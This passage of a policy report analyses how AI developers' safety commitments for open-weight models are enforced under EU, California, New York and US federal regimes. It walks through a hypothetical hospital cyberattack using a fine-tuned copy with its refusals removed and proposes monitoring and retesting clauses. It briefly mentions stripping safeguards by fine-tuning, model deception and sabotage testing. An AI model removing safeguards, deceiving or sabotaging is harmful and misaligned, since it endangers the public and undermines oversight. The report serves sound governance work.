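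Meta has nevertheless taken some of its language from the Code, as has Google. Both promise to revisit a framework that "has been materially undermined", almost exactly the Code's wording. For companies that want to follow the Code closely, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns much of it into ready-made clauses.

### California's SB 53 and the duty to keep one's word

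SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework for their frontier models. The framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, what criteria trigger an update, and how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI's and Microsoft's clauses on publishing revisions each scored five points, but they mostly restate what California already required.

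The law also requires the company to comply with its framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including misleading statements about compliance. So an ordinary promise, such as Microsoft's promise to repeat certain tests every six months, can become enforceable for any model the law covers. But the penalty is small for a company like Meta, which takes in $1 million in less than three minutes.

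A law like this could encourage companies to promise less. A company that writes "we will retest the model every six months" risks a penalty if it misses a test, but "we may retest the model as appropriate" creates almost no risk. SB 53 partly prevents this by specifying what a framework must cover, but it sets no minimum frequency for monitoring or retesting released models, so a company can still meet its commitments by following a very weak process.

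The main problem for open weights is that SB 53 requires a framework only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold Muse Spark Open probably didn't reach. Meta's April framework also covers smaller models if they are capable enough, but it's unclear whether the attorney general could penalise Meta for breaking a promise about a model that the law didn't require it to cover.

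California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines incidents narrowly, as deaths or injuries caused by loss of control or by unauthorised access to a model's weights, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". That is a risk that a single event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike the EU's Code, SB 53 doesn't require developers to search for incidents.

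### New York's RAISE Act and the threat of federal preemption

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same computing threshold as SB 53, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

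Congress could override, or preempt, both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law to replace many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so both laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. A federal safety law was still only a possibility when the White House announced its accord with AI companies in September 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

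If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their main duties, developers would lose the clearest legal reason in the United States to follow their own frameworks.

### The White House accord and its first deadlines

Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but that Microsoft didn't sign.

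*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent auditor should then do its own assessment, and a board committee should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

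The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
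- By the same date, it will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The dates make the accord easier to check, since journalists can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on December 31 and keep its word without receiving any findings for a year. Trump called the accord morally binding, and it carries no penalties.

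For open weights, the content of the control standards will matter more than the date. The companies say they are concerned that models might "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They can control this for models on their own machines. A standard written for such models could omit downloaded copies, leaving the auditor nothing to check about them. Meta and NVIDIA, the signatories with the largest recent open models, could avoid this by having the auditor repeat the release-day tests on fine-tuned copies.

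| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| NVIDIA | Signed later | Not on the August 2025 list | Signed |

### Could the FTC treat a broken promise as deception?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is "material", meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC has long used this power against companies that break their privacy promises. Facebook, now Meta, reached a settlement with the FTC in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

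The same reasoning could apply to a safety promise. The ban has no computing threshold, so it could cover Gemma 4, gpt-oss or Aion Instruct, which the AI laws mostly leave out. If Google did nothing to monitor "downstream model usage" of Gemma 4, its statement that it remains committed to doing so could be deceptive, even though the clause scored zero for detail.

The FTC would find such a case difficult. Google could point to almost any activity as monitoring, and would probably argue that people choose Gemma because it is free and runs on a laptop, not because of a sentence in a technical report. A business customer that had relied on a specific promise to test every six months would be a much better witness. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically gets an order against the company and seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

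### An example: a cyberattack with a modified open model

Suppose on 1 March 2027, criminals use a fine-tuned copy of Muse Spark Open to break into hospital networks in Germany, California and New York. Whoever fine-tuned it removed its refusals and trained it on hacking. The attack causes $300 million in damage but no deaths or injuries. On 10 March, investigators tell Meta that the model wrote the malware. Assume Muse Spark Open is above the EU's computing threshold but below the American thresholds.

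| Regime | Whom Meta must tell | By when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody, as Meta didn't sign; a signatory would tell the same authorities | 15 March for a signatory |
| SB 53 | Probably nobody | 25 March if the law applied |
| RAISE Act | Probably nobody | 13 March if Meta determined on 10 March that the law applied |
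| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | No deadline |
| Seoul commitments | Nobody in particular | No deadline |
| FTC | Nobody, but Meta must not mislead the public about the attack | No deadline |

If the attack had irreversibly disrupted the hospitals' operations, a signatory to the Code would have had only until 12 March.

The American laws don't cover the attack because the model is too small and the damage is below $1 billion. SB 53 also counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and criminals directed this one. The laws would much more clearly apply to a larger model that caused $2 billion in damage while acting on its own.

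If the criminals had used a different model, its developer might not have to report anything. Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Aion Instruct are probably below all the thresholds, so Google, OpenAI and Microsoft would have no duty under the AI laws, even though all three signed the Code. NVIDIA would be in the same position as Meta if the criminals had used a Nemotron model above the EU's threshold.

The person who modified the model probably has no reporting duty either. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that would take over 900,000 hours on an NVIDIA H100 chip running at full speed. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than that. Under EU cybersecurity law, the German hospital would have to alert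 its national authorities within 24 hours, but it wouldn't have to tell Meta and might not know which model the attackers had used.

### Is a derivative still the developer's model?

EU law is unclear on whether Meta must report an attack that used a copy of its model changed by somebody else. Recital 115, which helps to explain the AI Act, requires a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Meta could argue that the attackers used a different model, and that the attackers' own training caused the harm.

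The better reading is that Meta should report. The Code counts indirect involvement, includes use by "other actors", and recognises that one model can have many fine-tuned versions. It also asks signatories to help anyone who modifies their models report incidents, which would make little sense if those incidents didn't count. And if a lightly modified copy were no longer Meta's model, it would have no provider under the one-third rule, so nobody would have to report incidents involving it.

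The Commission hasn't clarified whether the duty to report serious incidents covers derivatives below the one-third threshold. Its draft guidance on incidents (European Commission, 2025) covers high-risk AI systems and expressly leaves out the reporting duty for general-purpose models. *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves open. A sentence confirming that the duty covers these derivatives would settle most of the argument.

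Under California's law, if the harm was too small to count as a catastrophe, whether a developer had to report a death could depend on which licence it had chosen. One kind of critical safety incident is an "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The Apache and MIT licences let anyone modify a model, so removing its refusals is authorised. NVIDIA's licence from October 2025 ends the rights of a user who disables a guardrail without a suitable replacement, so the same act might be unauthorised.

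## How have outside reviewers graded the promises, and what would a stronger one say?

Outside reviewers have given the five developers low marks, mostly because their commitments are vague. In the most detailed review, OpenAI scored highest of the five, at 33 per cent. But these reviewers graded whole safety frameworks and paid little attention to what a company will do about weights it has already published.

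### How the reviews work

METR used the simplest method in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, checking twelve policies for nine elements without scoring them. The policies of Meta, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft contain all nine. NVIDIA's contains five and lacks thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting a deployment, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, and a testing schedule.

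Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, and adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. (SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this.)

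The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the grades. The index didn't include Microsoft or NVIDIA.

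| Developer | METR: elements present | SaferAI: overall | SaferAI: risk treatment | Future of Life Institute: overall, out of 4.3 | Future of Life Institute: safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 9 of 9 | 21% | 20% | 1.32 | C- |
| OpenAI | 9 of 9 | 33% | 38% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google | 9 of 9 | 20% | 27% | 2.01 | C |
| Microsoft | 9 of 9 | 18% | 28% | Not graded | Not graded |
| NVIDIA | 5 of 9 | 16% | 14% | Not graded | Not graded |

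The "risk treatment" part of SaferAI's review covers safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic got the highest overall score from both SaferAI (34 per cent) and the institute (2.66).

Some of these scores are out of date. SaferAI's score for Meta is for the 2025 framework, which Meta replaced in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

The reviewers disagree most about Google and Meta. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead, while the institute put Google well ahead. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, also favoured Google, giving Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, according to Stelling and colleagues. The ratings differ mainly because SaferAI graded only what companies had written in their frameworks, while the others also considered things like published safety research.

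Google DeepMind has objected to that approach. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in SaferAI's 2024 ratings, then fell behind in July 2025. The company replied that SaferAI hadn't taken all of its safety efforts into account. That is true, and SaferAI left some out deliberately. Google may well do more than it has promised, but nobody can hold a company to a practice it could drop without telling anyone.

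### What they found on monitoring and retesting

Nine of the twelve policies passed METR's check on the timing of tests, but Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave seven companies 10 per cent or less for how often they commit to testing. At least four companies therefore passed METR's check despite receiving one of these low scores.

Microsoft did better than most because it promises to repeat some tests every six months. It got 50 per cent for considering how fine-tuning and better tools can make an existing model more capable. Only Anthropic matched that score, and seven companies got 10 per cent or less.

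SaferAI also checked whether companies would keep testing their safeguards after release. On one of these criteria, it gave Google 75 per cent for an earlier wording of its post-market monitoring clause. That seems generous, since the current clause earned only two of six points in this report, and Stelling and colleagues themselves note that Google doesn't commit to testing its safeguards periodically.

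Meta scored unusually well on looking for new kinds of risk after release, with 50 per cent for its process and 75 per cent for feeding the results back into its assessments. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on each of these measures. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside testers publish.

The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's index were more concerned about companies withdrawing promises. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. This is directly relevant to clauses about later releases, because a pledge to hold back a model is the hardest kind for a company to keep. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), had already criticised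 companies for lacking measurable thresholds and clear triggers for mitigations.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which measures how much companies disclose, found that they were especially secretive about how people use their main models after release and what effects the models have. Developers of open models scored above average overall, but a company can disclose a lot about how it built a model and still know little about what happens to it after release.

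### Did anyone grade open-weight release separately?

Only the Future of Life Institute graded these promises, and only in part. One of its 37 indicators covers whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning. The institute recorded that Llama 4 had no tamper-resistant safeguards. It also recorded that Meta was keeping its best model's weights private. That was true in June, but it no longer fully described Meta's policy once Muse Spark Open came out in October.

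This indicator covers protections that a company builds in before release, so a developer would get no credit here for retesting its open models every month. Under the institute's privacy indicator, downloadable weights count in a company's favour because people can run the model without sending the company their data. An expert could therefore mark the same release down for safety and up for privacy.

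SaferAI had no separate category for open weights, and some of its criteria suit them badly. For example, it gave companies credit for guarding weights against theft, a criterion on which Amazon scored 74 per cent and Meta 10 per cent.

### Who promises something more specific?

Two companies outside the five have set firmer testing schedules. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model had improved by a set amount, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques. Anthropic admitted in the policy that it used a time limit because it could not measure the effect of those techniques directly. The same problem affects every open model. However, Anthropic keeps its main models closed, and it replaced that version of the policy in February 2026.

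Naver, a South Korean company, set a three-month interval between assessments, or less if a model's performance had increased sixfold. SaferAI gave this schedule 90 per cent. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Naver describing it as "our goal", so missing a quarterly assessment wouldn't clearly break a promise.

Amazon also publishes an open-weight model, Ergo. In its framework, Amazon says it will re-evaluate deployed models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". The evaluation team must report any result above a danger threshold to the executive in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. This reassessment clause scores three points, for specifying who acts, the trigger and the action, and it uses the word "will". It would do little for Ergo, because improvements made by outsiders aren't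 Amazon updates and so wouldn't trigger a re-evaluation. Even if Ergo is capable enough for the framework to cover it, Amazon could leave the published version untested indefinitely.

Thinking Machines Lab's proposal for staged release is more promising. In its July 2026 policy, the lab suggests starting with access through a monitored service, fine-tuning on its own servers, or access for vetted defenders. Each stage "should widen access only when the evidence supports it". This later-release clause gets one point for its trigger (the next widening of access) and one for its action (holding access where it is). The lab doesn't say who will judge the evidence.

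Staging helps because the early stages produce logs from which the developer can learn how people try to misuse the model. Meta did something similar with Muse Spark, though it hadn't promised to. The lab also admits that while defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, wider access gives more people the chance to misuse them.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before the lab released it: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as sabotage. The lab concluded that Inkling probably added no material risk beyond that of existing open models, but it hasn't promised to check whether that remains true.

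### What do the Chinese developers publish?

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published a safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. DeepSeek and Z.ai release the weights of their best models, while Alibaba keeps its best model closed and releases the weights of other Qwen models. The institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the three companies' open models. It gave DeepSeek an overall grade of F and the other two a D-. It didn't grade Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.

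Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) signed the Seoul commitments, but Stelling and colleagues list it as one of six signatories that hadn't published the framework they had promised. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't sign the commitments.

All three have signed a set of Chinese industry commitments that ask companies to "adopt appropriate security and safety measures for open-source initiatives". The commitments are unusual among safety pledges in mentioning open models at all, but this wording scores zero.

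A voluntary Chinese standard on risk management is more useful. It lists criteria for judging how a company monitors its AI systems: who does the monitoring, what it covers, how often it happens, which tools the company uses and how fast the company responds. These are close to the criteria used in this report, except that they leave out the public record. If DeepSeek published one page addressing them for its latest model, its monitoring clause would be more specific than Google's for Gemma. However, the standard is for assessing companies and doesn't require them to publish anything.

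### Proposals for firmer rules

Under METR's template framework, which companies can copy, a model that could help non-experts cause more than 100 deaths with chemical or biological weapons "would not be released with openly available weights". None of the five companies has stated such a rule so plainly. It leaves much less to argue about than Google's test of whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

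METR suggests a hacking threshold that outsiders could test. A model crosses it if it can solve challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and do so half the time. Companies need numbers like this because otherwise they can retest a model, find it more dangerous, and still decide that nothing important has changed.

METR also advises developers to filter hazardous chemical and biological material out of their training data. It cites a study, *Deep Ignorance*, which presents filtering as a way to make an open model's safeguards harder to remove. OpenAI had less success with filtering in gpt-oss, so a company that relies on it should keep checking whether outsiders have put the knowledge back.

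The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. One objective is for developers to collect information about misuse after deployment and respond to it. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer that wants to bind itself has to write its own clause.

### Three clauses a developer could keep

The clauses below are for a developer that has published a capable model and cannot control the copies. The first covers monitoring.

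> On the first working day of each month, for five years after release, the Model Safety Team will search Hugging Face, GitHub and the AI Incident Database for copies of this model that no longer refuse dangerous requests, and for reports of harm involving it. Within 14 days, the team will publish a dated summary of what it found, even if it found nothing.

The five years run from release, so the company can't end its duty by taking down its own download page, as it might under the EU's Code of Practice.

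The reassessment clause uses the company's own copy of the model.

> Every six months, for two years after release, the Model Safety Team will fine-tune our copy of this model with the best publicly known methods, using at least as much computing power as in the release-day tests. The team will then repeat those tests and publish the new scores beside the old ones within 45 days.

Without the minimum for computing power, a company could make a weak attempt at fine-tuning and report that the model was still safe.

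The later-release clause borrows METR's threshold for hacking.

> We will not publish the weights of a more capable model unless we have retested our latest open model and published the results within the past six months. If the retested model can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours, the board's safety committee will withhold the new weights unless it has published, at least 30 days before release, test results showing that the new model stays below that level after the same fine-tuning.

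| Point | Watching | Reassessment | Later-release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Model Safety Team | Model Safety Team | The board's safety committee |
| What is watched | Two download sites and an incident database | Scores after fine-tuning | The retest scores |
| Trigger | First working day of each month | Every six months | A score at the threshold |
| Action | Search for dangerous copies and reports of harm | Fine-tune and repeat the tests | Withhold the new weights |
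| Deadline | 14 days | 45 days | 30 days before release |
| Public record | Monthly summary | New scores beside the old | Test results for the new model |
| Score | 6, "will" | 6, "will" | 6, "will" |

All three clauses cover downloaded copies. The monitoring clause requires the team to search for altered copies, and the reassessment results apply to everyone's copy because the files are identical.

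The clauses earn full marks because they follow the scheme point by point. More importantly, a company could keep them and still do very little. It could search carelessly, or fine-tune the model badly despite spending the money. Outsiders have a good defence against poor fine-tuning because they can run the same tests on the same weights. If a university group gets a much higher hacking score than the company reported, the company has to explain the difference. A promise to let an outside group repeat each retest and publish whatever it finds would be stronger still, and would meet the criterion on which SaferAI gave all twelve companies zero.

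Suppose a company releases a model under these clauses on 1 March 2027. Its first monthly search is on 1 April, and the summary is due by 15 April. The first retest starts on 1 September, with scores due by 16 October. If the model has crossed the hacking threshold and the company wants to publish the weights of a stronger one on 1 December, it must post the stronger model's results online by 1 November. Anyone outside the company could check these dates. To release the stronger model in June, the company would have to run the first retest earlier.

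Most parts of the clauses already appear in some developer's framework or practice. Microsoft has the six-month interval, OpenAI did the hostile fine-tuning for gpt-oss, and NVIDIA uses public incident databases. Stelling and colleagues make the same point about whole frameworks, calculating that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median of 18 per cent.

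### Objections and replies

An obvious objection to retesting is its cost. OpenAI designed its gpt-oss study around an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. If each retest cost that much, four would cost at least $4 million. They would also take up the time of staff who might otherwise test newer and more dangerous models, though repeating a test should take less staff time than designing it did. Meta could easily afford this, but a small developer might decide not to publish weights at all. The clauses should therefore apply only to models that came fairly close to a danger threshold on release day.

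Publishing the findings is a more serious problem. A monthly list of models that no longer refuse dangerous requests would help criminals find them, so the watching clause calls for a summary instead of a list of links. The team could report, for example, that it found twelve such copies, asked the hosts to remove them, and saw no reports of harm. A retest that crosses a threshold is harder to handle, because the score itself is useful to attackers. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. A developer could do that first and use the 45 days to warn businesses that run the model. In an extreme case it might be right to delay publication further, and a clause could allow this if the company had to announce the delay.

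Lawyers will also object to precise promises, since a law like SB 53 can penalise a company for breaking them. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create legal liability but argue that accountability is the purpose of a framework. That argument won't persuade a lawyer whose job is to reduce the company's legal risk. Customers may have more influence, since a hospital choosing between two open models, for example, has good reason to prefer the one whose developer will tell it when the safeguards stop working.

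Developers also face rivals who promise nothing. If Meta holds back a model for three months and DeepSeek publishes an equally capable one in the meantime, Meta loses customers without keeping that capability from attackers. The institute's expert panel saw this reasoning across the industry and feared that it encourages a race to the bottom.

This is a strong argument against the later-release clause, but not against the other two. A company can search for dangerous copies and retest a model whatever its competitors do, because neither delays a release. A developer could add an exception to the later-release clause that lets it go ahead if another open model has already crossed the same threshold in a published test. The developer should have to name that model and publish both sets of results. The exception would weaken the clause, and Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of releases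 that each add only a little risk would still apply. But a company is more likely to keep a promise with a narrow, public exception than one it will want to abandon as soon as a rival releases something better.
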